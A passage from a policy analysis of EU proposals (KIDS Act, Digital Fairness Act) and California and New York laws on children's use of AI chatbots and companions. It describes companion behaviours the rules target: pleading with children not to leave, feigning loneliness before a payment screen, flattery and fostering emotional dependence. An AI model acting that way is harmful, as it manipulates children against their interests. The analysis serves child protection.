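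Article 14(1)(b) allows for this case with an exception where reuse is necessary for safety. The scope of the exception depends on how widely "necessary" is read. On a narrow reading, the provider may keep a short record that a child mentioned suicide on a certain date, and use it only to respond more carefully next time. A provider could argue for keeping much more, because a child's decline may show only in small remarks over several weeks, and the software would have to store all of them to detect it.

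This is the best argument for a wide exception, but accepting it would mean continuously recording a child's moods, which is close to the practice that worries the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. It would also undo most of the limit's effect, because a full record of a child's state of mind, even if collected for safety reasons, is all the information a companion app needs to make her dependent on it.

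A provider could keep the two uses apart. One program would screen messages for signs of danger and write a brief record to a separate store that the software playing the character could not access. When the child returned, the system would add an instruction to the model's input, such as to check on her and not help with a farewell letter without asking questions. The record would expire after some weeks. An authority could verify the separation by examining what the software adds to the model's input. The system would still have to screen every message, and it would sometimes misjudge a joke or a song lyric.

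The exception permits a chatbot to remember but does not by itself require it to do anything useful with the memory. A provider that switched memory off would therefore comply with Article 14(1)(b), and the girl would still be left with her cheerful letter. Parliament and the Council could improve the provision by stating what a provider must keep after a child discloses suicidal thoughts, how long it must keep it, and how it may use the record.

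Two further details could determine how much the limit achieves. The first is who can change the setting, since a limit that applies by default can normally be switched off. If the child can do it herself, a companion might ask her to, perhaps by writing that it would love to remember her birthday. If only a parent can, a 16-year-old may have to explain why she wants a chatbot to remember her. The second is what counts as "previous interactions". In many apps, a chat with one character can continue in a single thread for months, and the software keeps feeding earlier messages from that thread to the model. If the limit applied only between separate conversations, a provider could avoid it by keeping each chat in one continuous thread.

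The limit would also apply to memory that has nothing to do with friendship. A general chatbot could no longer recall by default that a boy has dyslexia and prefers short paragraphs. The safety exception might let it remember his nut allergy when he asks for a recipe, although the exception was probably written with other cases in mind.

### Risk assessment and monitoring

Providers would have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and keep monitoring them afterwards. According to Roeingh, micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring but not from the assessment or the other duties. A company with fewer than 50 staff can still reach a very large number of children with a companion app, because it can rent its language model from another company.

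An assessment before release can find some problems with little effort, such as the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues detected with a simulated user, but it can show little about what happens to a child after six months of daily conversation. To learn that, the provider needs records of real use, such as how many minors talk to the app late at night and whether their sessions are getting longer. The exemption therefore removes the duty most likely to detect dependence, and the exempt companies may have little experience in protecting children.

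The Commission's exemption for small companies is understandable, since a start-up with ten employees cannot run a research department. Basing the exemption on the number of minors who use the product might be a better compromise. A company with 20 employees and a million teenage users would then have to monitor them, but a school project with 300 users would be exempt.

The assessment also makes enforcement easier, because the authority can demand the document and penalise a provider that never wrote one, without having to prove that any child became dependent. But the provider's own assessment may not be trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, supports the proposal but wants its protections "independently verified" (*Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, 2026).

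### Chatbots inside social networks and games

Many children encounter a chatbot in an app they already use, without choosing to install one. Article 14 would bar social networks, video-sharing platforms and games from automatically activating an embedded chatbot for minors or displaying it prominently to them. These services also could not encourage minors to use the chatbot, and would have to make opting out easy.

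Snapchat would have to stop enabling My AI automatically for younger users and stop pinning it to the top of their chat lists. These duties would be among the easiest in the Act to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance in a few minutes with a test account, without having to assess emotional dependence.

These requirements fit games less well. In some games, talking to an AI character is part of the plot, so designers can't easily hide the character in a settings menu. If such a character counts as an AI companion, applying the rule literally could make the game unlawful for minors, even if the character only gives directions.

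### Is there a minimum age?

The proposal sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, its age limits restrict independent account creation by under-15s on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. In the days before publication, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, which relied on Reuters, described a ban on chatbots for children under 15, though it added that the draft could still change.

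On those services, children under 13 could not normally have an account. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that these accounts would limit contacts and cap use at one hour a day. Teenagers could open their own account from age 15.

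Article 14 would require tools that let parents enable and control access to chatbots. An 11-year-old could therefore use ChatGPT or a companion app with a parent's permission, but could not have an ordinary social network account even with permission. Chatbot providers could still set a higher minimum age in their own terms, as most now do. The social media limits would also keep younger children from using some embedded chatbots, such as My AI, which requires a Snapchat account.

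Galissaire questions this difference. She argues that social media and chatbots may need different safeguards, but that the distinction should rest on evidence, not assumptions about which technology is more dangerous. This is a good point about companions, since French teenagers were about as likely to report spending too much time on them as on AI inside social media, and some 11- and 12-year-olds already confide in AI.

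There are also arguments for the Commission's choice. A chatbot does not expose a child to strangers or to an audience of classmates, and a ban that included general chatbots would take away a tool many children use to find things out. But how well the parental switch works depends on how well parents understand the product. In the French survey, 44% of parents whose children use generative AI did not feel at ease with that use. Some of them would probably refuse a harmless tutor, and others would probably approve a companion because it looked like a tutor.

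### Supervision, fines and the existing laws

The KIDS Act would rely largely on existing authorities. Article 34(2) puts AI companions and general conversational chatbots under the AI Act's supervisory system, while Article 34(1) leaves social networks, video-sharing platforms, gaming platforms and app stores to the DSA's authorities. Data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data.

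| | AI Act, Article 5 | DSA, Article 28 | KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Any AI system | Online platforms accessible to minors | Companions and general chatbots accessible to minors |
| Central test | Manipulation or exploitation with significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Appropriate and proportionate protection | Likely emotional dependence, plus specific duties on memory, access and display |
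| Small companies | Included, with lower maximum fines | Micro and small enterprises exempt | Exempt only from monitoring after release |
| Supervision | Market surveillance authorities | National coordinators, or the Commission for very large platforms | The AI Act's supervisory system |

The proposal would cover standalone companion apps that fall outside the DSA and harms that do not meet the threshold in Article 5 of the AI Act. Both existing laws would remain in force, so a chatbot that manipulated a child into injuring herself could still lead to the AI Act's higher fines. For platforms, the KIDS Act would make some of the DSA's voluntary guidance binding.

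Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, shows how complicated the division of supervision could become. The DSA's authorities supervise Snapchat as a platform, the AI Act's authorities would supervise the chatbot, and a data protection authority would deal with anything it stored about the child. Article 34(7) addresses coordination between authorities. The arrangement for chatbots depends on the AI Act authorities, which some member states were late in choosing.

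LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue and that investigations would have to finish within 90 days. Platforms would also have to submit compliance plans to the Commission and have an independent auditor examine new products. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called this "reversing the burden of proof". However, LaCasse mainly describes how the rules would apply to very large online platforms, so the maker of a small standalone companion app might not face the same audits and deadlines.

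### Objections

Roeingh objects that the proposal distinguishes companions from general chatbots but gives both the same duties, so the distinction has little legal significance. But if companions had stricter duties, a provider could avoid them by relabeling its product as an assistant while keeping its affectionate character. The Future of Life Institute welcomes putting both in a single framework, and Virginia's technology commission likewise found that the risks come from features any chatbot can have. Roeingh's objection is stronger for memory. A companion's memory serves mainly to sustain the relationship, while a general chatbot's often helps with the task, so Parliament and the Council could reasonably let general chatbots keep study preferences and similar practical details.

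Roeingh also complains that Article 14 does not expressly address model training. Flattery, for example, can come from training rather than a setting in the app. But the wording covers "system behaviours", whatever produced them, so the provider would still have to correct the flattery by retraining the model, changing its instructions or filtering its replies.

That answer works for OpenAI, which trains the model behind ChatGPT, but less well for a companion start-up that rents a model and cannot retrain it. The start-up can choose another supplier, but all of them may use similar training methods. This gap would narrow if the law required model developers to test for flattery towards young users and share the results with the companies that build on their models.

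Critics also fear that European children will lose useful tools. Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) raises this concern in its title. A provider might find it cheaper to exclude European minors than to build a separate version for them. That would be a loss for them, since 89% of the teenagers familiar with generative AI in the French survey named at least one benefit. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, discusses US bills and argues that parental controls suit differing families better than bans or sweeping restrictions.

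The Commission chose parental control rather than a ban for chatbots, so the objection is weaker against this proposal than against an age limit. Children can also do without most of what Article 14 would remove. For example, a chatbot can help a child with chemistry without claiming to miss her. The main exception is the memory limit, which would take away something useful.

The Act could also affect adults, because a provider must establish their age before offering them the full product. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposal would put online services behind age gates and undermine every user's privacy. How much privacy users would lose depends mostly on how providers check age. CCIA Europe, a technology industry lobby, told Reuters that the Act would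 also create "legal overlap and duplication", as LaCasse reports. The division of responsibility for My AI among three sets of authorities partly supports that complaint.

### Where the proposal stands

The Act is at an early stage. The European Commission invited comments on the text in *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and organisations were still sending them in December 2026. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted negotiating positions. The DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption and the AI Act just over three, so the KIDS Act may not be binding for some time.

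Member states may pursue their own measures before the EU KIDS Act is finished. Industry associations have urged all 27 governments to complete the Act first, according to CCIA's *Prioritise completing the EU KIDS Act over pursuit of national measures*. Their members would rather deal with one set of rules than several.

Parliament may want stricter rules for companions than the Commission has proposed. The European Parliament (2025) requested an age limit of 16 for risky companions, which the parental tools in Article 14 only partly meet. It also asked the Commission to consider a ban on human-like features. This would go well beyond the rule against likely dependence, since it could forbid a chatbot to express affection regardless of the effect on the child.

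## What would the proposed Digital Fairness Act add?

The Digital Fairness Act would make it easier to act against a company whose chatbot pressures a child into buying something. It would do much less for a child who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a problem the European Commission left mainly to the KIDS Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. It would rewrite the EU's rules on how businesses treat consumers, in shops as well as online, so most of it has little to do with conversational AI. But an article on addictive features covers some AI interactions, and other provisions deal with AI agents that act for consumers.

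### Why replace the directive?

The Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and move its contents into a regulation. The European Commission argues in the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that one directly applicable law would replace 27 national versions and leave less room for conflicting interpretations. It adds that the directive predates the "attention economy", digital subscriptions and in-app purchases.

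Enforcement may be the more important reason. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission wants to investigate some cross-border cases itself, and it can only enforce rules that apply directly. Under such rules, if teenagers in every member state used a Californian company's manipulative companion app, the Commission could bring the case instead of leaving it to national consumer authorities.

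Article 3(3) of the regulation would also confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" under consumer law, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This matters for free apps, but so far the view rests on the Commission's guidance, which courts need not follow.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

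Article 5(3) of the proposal rewords the directive's test for vulnerable groups. It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

This changes little for a 13-year-old, since age is on both lists. It matters more for someone who has just turned 18 and confides in an AI companion after a bereavement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. Loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and a lonely student might struggle to show that her loneliness was grave enough to impair her judgment.

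The wording could also weaken protection for children. If a court applied the gravity condition to the whole list, an authority would have to prove that a child's age had impaired her judgment. The more natural reading applies the condition only to misfortunes and circumstances, but Parliament and the Council could easily make this explicit.

### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from building or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law already governs. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including the maker of a standalone companion app. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it would not require significant harm. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach would automatically count as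 an unfair practice.

The Act also contains a blacklist of ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances. A Chinese news report on a leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), lists all ten. Most concern online shopping, such as pre-ticked boxes, hidden prices and false claims about stock. None names chatbots, feigned emotion or guilt, but three could apply to a companion:

- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
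- repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision they have made
- faking a notification that someone has contacted the user

The last of these is awkward to apply to companion apps, because it is unclear whether anyone has contacted a child when a timer makes the software write "Luna is thinking of you" and send it to her phone. The provider would say that the message is real and that the child knows Luna is a character. An authority could reply that the notification imitates one from a friend to bring her back to the app. The authority's case would be stronger if the notification hid that Luna is software or announced a message that did not exist.

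Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add to this blacklist without proposing a new law. It could, for instance, ban characters from simulating distress when a user says goodbye. Sibony and colleagues support this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. The Commission may not use this power to change the essential elements of a law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a dispute over whether new absolute bans would do so.

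### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

Article 10 will matter much less for chatbots if "online interface" means only the buttons, menus and screens around a conversation. The DSA, whose wording Article 10 closely follows, defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. A companion app plainly fits that definition, but the sentences the model writes are less clearly part of how the provider designs or operates the app.

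There is a good argument that a chatbot's replies are part of its interface. Users get almost everything through the conversation, so the replies serve the purpose that menus and buttons serve in other software. The provider also chooses the character's instructions and can make the software insert a plea when a free allowance runs out. If the rules let providers manipulate users through a character in ways they prohibited in a pop-up, providers would have an obvious reason to move their sales pitches into the chat.

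The provider could argue that replies are content, like the dialogue in a novel, and that the blacklist is mostly about the layout of choices. It could add that it cannot predict each reply and that a user may have written the character. These arguments are somewhat persuasive for a single odd sentence, but much less so for a pattern that the provider built or knowingly left in place.

Consumer law can apply to a chatbot's messages even if they are not part of an interface. The existing directive covers any act or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the European Commission says the new regulation keeps the directive's substance. A character's plea to buy a subscription fits that description. A plea to keep talking probably does too, given Article 3(3). But if a chatbot agrees with a child that her friends despise her, and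 the provider gains nothing from the reply, the reply is hard to classify as a commercial practice.

Before the Commission published its proposal, DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a wider definition of commercial practices that would capture "all influences, designs, and interactions consumers encounter online". That definition would cover conversations with chatbots, but it could also turn consumer law into a general code for what they may write. A narrower solution would be to state that an online interface includes replies generated by a conversational system.

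### A character that sells a subscription

Suppose a companion app gives a 13-year-old 30 free messages a day. When she runs out, her favourite character, Luna, pleads with her to buy the paid tier so they can keep talking. The strength of the case would depend on exactly what Luna does.

| What the character does | Most relevant rule | What an authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to ask her father to buy the paid tier | Existing ban on urging children to buy, carried over | That it happened |
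| Keeps asking after she has declined | Blacklisted request to reverse a decision | That it happened, and that the chat is part of the interface |
| Writes that it will be lonely tonight, just before a payment screen appears | General ban on manipulative interfaces, or the rules on undue influence | That the plea is likely to manipulate, or significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision |

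The first version is already illegal, so the new Act would mainly add stronger enforcement. The Act would help most with the second version, where an authority could rely on a saved conversation instead of proving how it affected the child.

A careful company would choose the third version, which remains the hardest to punish. Luna never asks for money, and the payment screen may be clear. De Freitas and colleagues showed that pleading keeps adults talking, but they did not measure purchases. The provider's sales data would be better evidence. If children bought the paid tier twice as often after Luna wrote that she would be lonely as after a neutral message, the provider would struggle to deny that the plea had influenced them.

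### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) describe the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate interpersonal relationships to encourage continued interaction, which describes many companions.

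However, Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users turn such features off. It is unclear what would then be left of a companion app, since the simulated relationship is the product. A provider might offer a plainer chatbot that answers questions without professing affection, but few people who had chosen a companion would switch to it. A character might also beg the user not to switch. Article 29 would help address this because it prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital rules.

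The leaked draft required companies to offer this switch only to adults and left children's protection to the KIDS Act. If that limit stands, an adult could switch off a companion app's streaks while a 12-year-old might not be able to, because the KIDS Act may not cover plain daily rewards. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Digitalregeln* that the KIDS Act takes precedence where it overlaps with the Digital Fairness Act, but that does not help children where neither act covers them.

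EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had argued that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered this for attention-maximising features but rejected it, partly over concerns about business models and the consumer experience. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. She also fears that providers will cite the off switch to defend manipulation that other articles prohibit.

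Her criticism is particularly persuasive for AI companions, because someone who has come to rely on a character will find it hard to go into the settings and switch it off. An off switch is a more reasonable compromise for autoplay, which users don't see as a friend.

The rules on AI agents are meant to keep consumers in control when software makes purchases for them. They would matter to a child if a companion could also place orders, but they do not cover friendship or emotional pressure.

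### Advertising, prices and virtual currencies

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. This would extend the DSA's ban beyond online platforms, as the CERRE report recommended, so that it would also cover standalone chatbots. The article would also ban personalised advertising based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, whatever the consumer's age.

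An app that remembered a girl's worries about her looks and later recommended make-up would probably breach Article 12 if the provider knew her age. If the app instead recommended make-up in response to a message she had just written, the provider might call this contextual advertising, since it used no stored profile. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12.

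Article 13 would similarly prohibit profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would therefore bar a companion app from charging a 14-year-old more because its notes suggested she was lonely and unlikely to leave.

Neither article would oblige a trader to process extra data to find out who is a child. This protects privacy but gives providers an incentive not to find out. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), criticises the resulting gap in Article 13, which could still let minors receive personalised prices. A companion provider would find it harder than most shops to claim it didn't know a user was a child, because children tell their companions about school,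 birthdays and homework.

Some apps sell coins or gems that users spend on gifts for a character. Article 14 would require these apps to show what each item costs in real money. If a product is aimed at minors or the trader knows that minors use it, virtual currencies would have to be off by default for them until a parent approves. This would be useful because a child may not realise that a 500-gem bouquet costs €5. Article 15 would also ban selling minors loot boxes, which are virtual purchases with unpredictable contents.

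### The dispute over the proposal

The Commission estimates that each year the Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers, including the value of lost time, and cost businesses €678 million, about a twentieth as much. But these estimates cover the whole digital consumer economy, and much of the benefit depends on how one values time that people did not mean to spend online. They are therefore weak evidence about how the Act would affect children's use of AI companions.

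Companies dispute the need for new rules. According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025), Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the public consultation that existing EU law already addresses the harms. In March 2026, industry associations complained in a joint letter, DigitalEurope's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that the plans contradicted the Commission's promise to simplify regulation. The companies have a point about the directive, because its general clauses could already cover a chatbot character that pleads with users. But an authority has to argue such a case from broad principles, and Domínguez de Olazábal observes that deceptive design spread despite those principles. In Busch and colleagues, the law professor Christoph Busch is more favourable to the proposal. He calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing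 legislation.

### Fines and timetable

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover data were unavailable. The Commission could fine a companion start-up with a worldwide turnover of €20 million up to €1.2 million. This is slightly less than the AI Act's maximum for the same company, but the Commission would not have to prove significant harm.

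The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces. Busch and colleagues cite a timeline in which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. According to 东方财富网, the German government said in October 2026 that it would rather amend the existing directive and that the Commission had not sufficiently shown the need for a regulation. If other governments agreed, they could still adopt most of the new protections for children. But the Commission would lose the legal basis for bringing cases itself, and enforcement against a companion app would again depend on national authorities.

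## What do California, New York and the bills in Congress require?

California and New York have enacted rules to protect minors who use chatbots, while Congress is still considering several bills. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires a chatbot's memory and notifications to be off by default for children and limits how long they can use it. New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, bars providers from offering minors any of twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery and claims to have feelings. The New York law applies from 1 January 2027, and most of California's requirements begin six months later.

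The Virginia technology commission counted almost 100 state chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 states with a law. Both governors signed after that count was finished. State chatbot laws differ a good deal in whom they cover. Colorado's, for example, requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis of SB 1119 (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

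### California's first law

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, dates from October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants.

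The provider must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made, without identifying anyone.

SB 243 also requires a provider that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These requirements are modest, because a child who talks to a character for just under three hours every evening might never see the break reminder, and a provider that avoids learning its users' ages has no duties specific to minors.

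### The bill Newsom vetoed

The legislature also passed a much stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, having sexual conversations, and validating the child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety.

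In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) reproduces, Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared the bill could unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and judge what it produces, and he promised to work on another bill the following year.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had similarly argued that a general chatbot could foreseeably give weight-loss tips to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder, and that the company would still be liable. The coalition also pointed out that a good answer should sometimes defer to what a child believes, as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa.

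Newsom had a good reason to object to the legal standard. The bill required a near-guarantee against both flattery and encouraging self-harm. This is unrealistic for flattery, because hardly any provider could show that its chatbot was incapable of agreeing too readily with a child. Supporters could fairly defend the standard for self-harm by arguing that a company unable to stop its product from encouraging it should not be selling that product to 12-year-olds.

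### Which companies SB 1119 covers

SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI. Newsom signed the bill as part of a package on children's internet use, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition probably also covers some general chatbots, because a product qualifies if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when asked to. ChatGPT can do both. A provider might try to avoid the law by removing memory for everyone and arguing that its chatbot can no longer sustain a relationship. That would make a companion app much less attractive to customers, since memory is much of what they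 are buying.

Providers must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children. Those that exclude minors must explain publicly how they check age, but almost none of the other duties apply to them. Some companies may therefore bar teenagers rather than take on those duties, which would partly bring about the exclusion that Newsom wanted to avoid.

### Memory, notifications and time limits

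According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider that admits children must set four defaults which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- The child can spend no more than two hours a day on the company's companion chatbots.

An inspector could check all of these design rules with a test account. They are also more precise than the EU KIDS Act proposal, which limits memory but does not make clear who may turn it back on. In California, a 13-year-old cannot change a companion's memory setting, so the companion cannot persuade her to turn it on.

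The memory rule has sensible exceptions. A chatbot may use information that is necessary for the child's safety or that reflects the child's preferences, including educational settings. It could probably remember that a boy with dyslexia wants short paragraphs. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the provider may store conversations that the user can choose to continue, provided it doesn't build a lasting profile from them. It may also turn memory on by default for this age group if it has effective controls that keep memory from weakening its safety measures, such as by stopping the chatbot from reviving conversations on risky topics.

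The time limits are cruder because they treat an hour studying chemistry and an hour talking to a fictional boyfriend alike if both are spent on the same covered chatbot. A 17-year-old who has spent two hours on an essay would have to stop, and if she has no linked parent account, the provider may not lift the limit. But she could open another company's chatbot, as could a child who is dependent on chatbots, because the daily limit applies to each company separately. No experiment described so far has tested whether a limit of one hour, or any other length, reduces dependence.

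Parents can relax every default, and can block access entirely for a child under 16. The law requires providers to promote these controls with reminders and tutorials. By January 2028, and every two years after that, providers must also test the safety features with real children and parents to see whether people can find and use them. This testing is useful because many parents in the French survey felt unsupported. But a parent who considers a companion harmless can still turn on its memory and notifications in a few minutes.

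### What a chatbot may not say to a child

SB 1119 also requires providers to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of reply. This replaces AB 1064's near-guarantee with a duty to make a serious effort. Several of the rules cover obvious dangers, such as sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others cover offering to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device, and discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult.

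The less familiar rules deal with attachment. Under them, a provider must try to stop its chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, sentient or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship with her
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support
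- praising or flattering her out of proportion to the context
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging her to hide her use or get around parental controls

These rules make for a much easier case than EU law does against the companion that begs a 13-year-old not to go to bed because it will be lonely. The companion is discouraging a break and claiming an emotion, and a prosecutor would not have to show significant harm, as under the AI Act, or likely dependence, as under the proposed EU KIDS Act. The character Luna, who asks for money so that she and the child can keep talking, would breach the rule on purchases. It is less clear whether the rules cover the most effective reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a hint that the companion has one more thing to say. The hint expresses no feeling and makes no demand, but it delays the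 user's departure, so a court could reasonably treat it as discouraging a break.

A prosecutor would still have to show that the provider's precautions were inadequate. A high rate of clingy messages across many test conversations would be strong evidence of this, much stronger than a single message from a character that a user wrote. The farewell audit shows that researchers can measure such a rate with few resources.

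The rule on emotional support is probably the hardest to apply. A chatbot may comfort a child whose friends have excluded her, but may not encourage her to rely on it for comfort. "You can always talk to me" seems to break the rule and "That sounds painful, is there someone at school you trust?" clearly does not, but many kind replies fall between the two.

Under a separate section on advertising, a provider may not use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertisements at her, or sell the personal information it gathers from her. It may show labelled advertisements based on her age, approximate location, device or an interest in goods that she has expressed in the current session. For example, a provider may show a make-up advertisement to a girl who asks which mascara lasts longest. Showing one to a girl who writes that she feels ugly would be hard to defend, because she has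 not expressed an interest in buying anything.

### When a child is in danger

A provider that admits children must have a documented crisis protocol that includes a clear referral to a helpline. If it determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to 988 (the American crisis line) or an equivalent service, or do both. It may notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

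This choice deals fairly well with the conflict that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child identified between protecting a child and respecting her privacy. A girl whose father hits her can reach a counsellor without the company alerting him. A later provision is drafted less carefully, with no express exception for danger at home. It requires a provider to notify a parent, if practicable, once the provider knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself on the basis of her conversations with the chatbot.

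In these cases the provider must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. These records could decide a lawsuit, because families otherwise have only what remains on the child's phone. But the provider must also keep the most painful messages of a child who survives, even if she wants them deleted.

### Risk assessments and audits

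From July 2027, providers must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment must explain how the provider tested for each harm. If the provider used only publicly available benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This is a good requirement because developers can tune a chatbot to pass a public test without making it safer in other conversations.

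The assessment covers physical and financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination, and psychological harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". The last phrase could leave out the children who most need protection. If an app has little effect on most 14-year-olds but a few lonely ones come to depend on it, the company could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed. The better reading is that a reasonable child may well be lonely at times, but the courts will have to decide.

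The enacted text contains two alternative sections on independent audits, and which one applies depends on a separate bill on the registration of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that this bill became law on 9 September 2026, so the second version should apply. It requires an audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years. A provider also needs a new audit before making a substantial change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The second version omits the first's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement for a signature under penalty of perjury, presumably because the auditor law deals with auditors separately.

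The weakest part of the law is that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The first audits will therefore fall mainly on the largest technology companies, while most specialised companion apps, whose whole business is the simulated relationship, will probably avoid them for years. An exemption based on the number of child users would make more sense, both in this law and in the EU proposal.

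The public will also see little of the audit results. Providers must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the state's attorney general, who can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) show that the legislature weakened this part of the bill. An earlier version would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, and another would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on those reports.

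### Penalties, lawsuits and a gap in 2027

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A large company's total penalty would depend mainly on how many children were affected. One negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on her behalf, can also sue a provider for breaking the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or outputs. The output rules cover unlawful advertising inside a conversation. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Families cannot use this right against a provider that skips its risk assessment or sells a child's personal information, so those duties depend on prosecutors to enforce them.

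SB 1119, the new law, gives families less than SB 243 in one respect. SB 243 lets an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation, while SB 1119 allows only actual damages, which are hard to calculate when the injury is months of poor sleep and lost friendships. The legislature also removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, both of which were in earlier drafts.

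| Date | What happens in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 1119 takes effect, and SB 243's special duties to known minors end |
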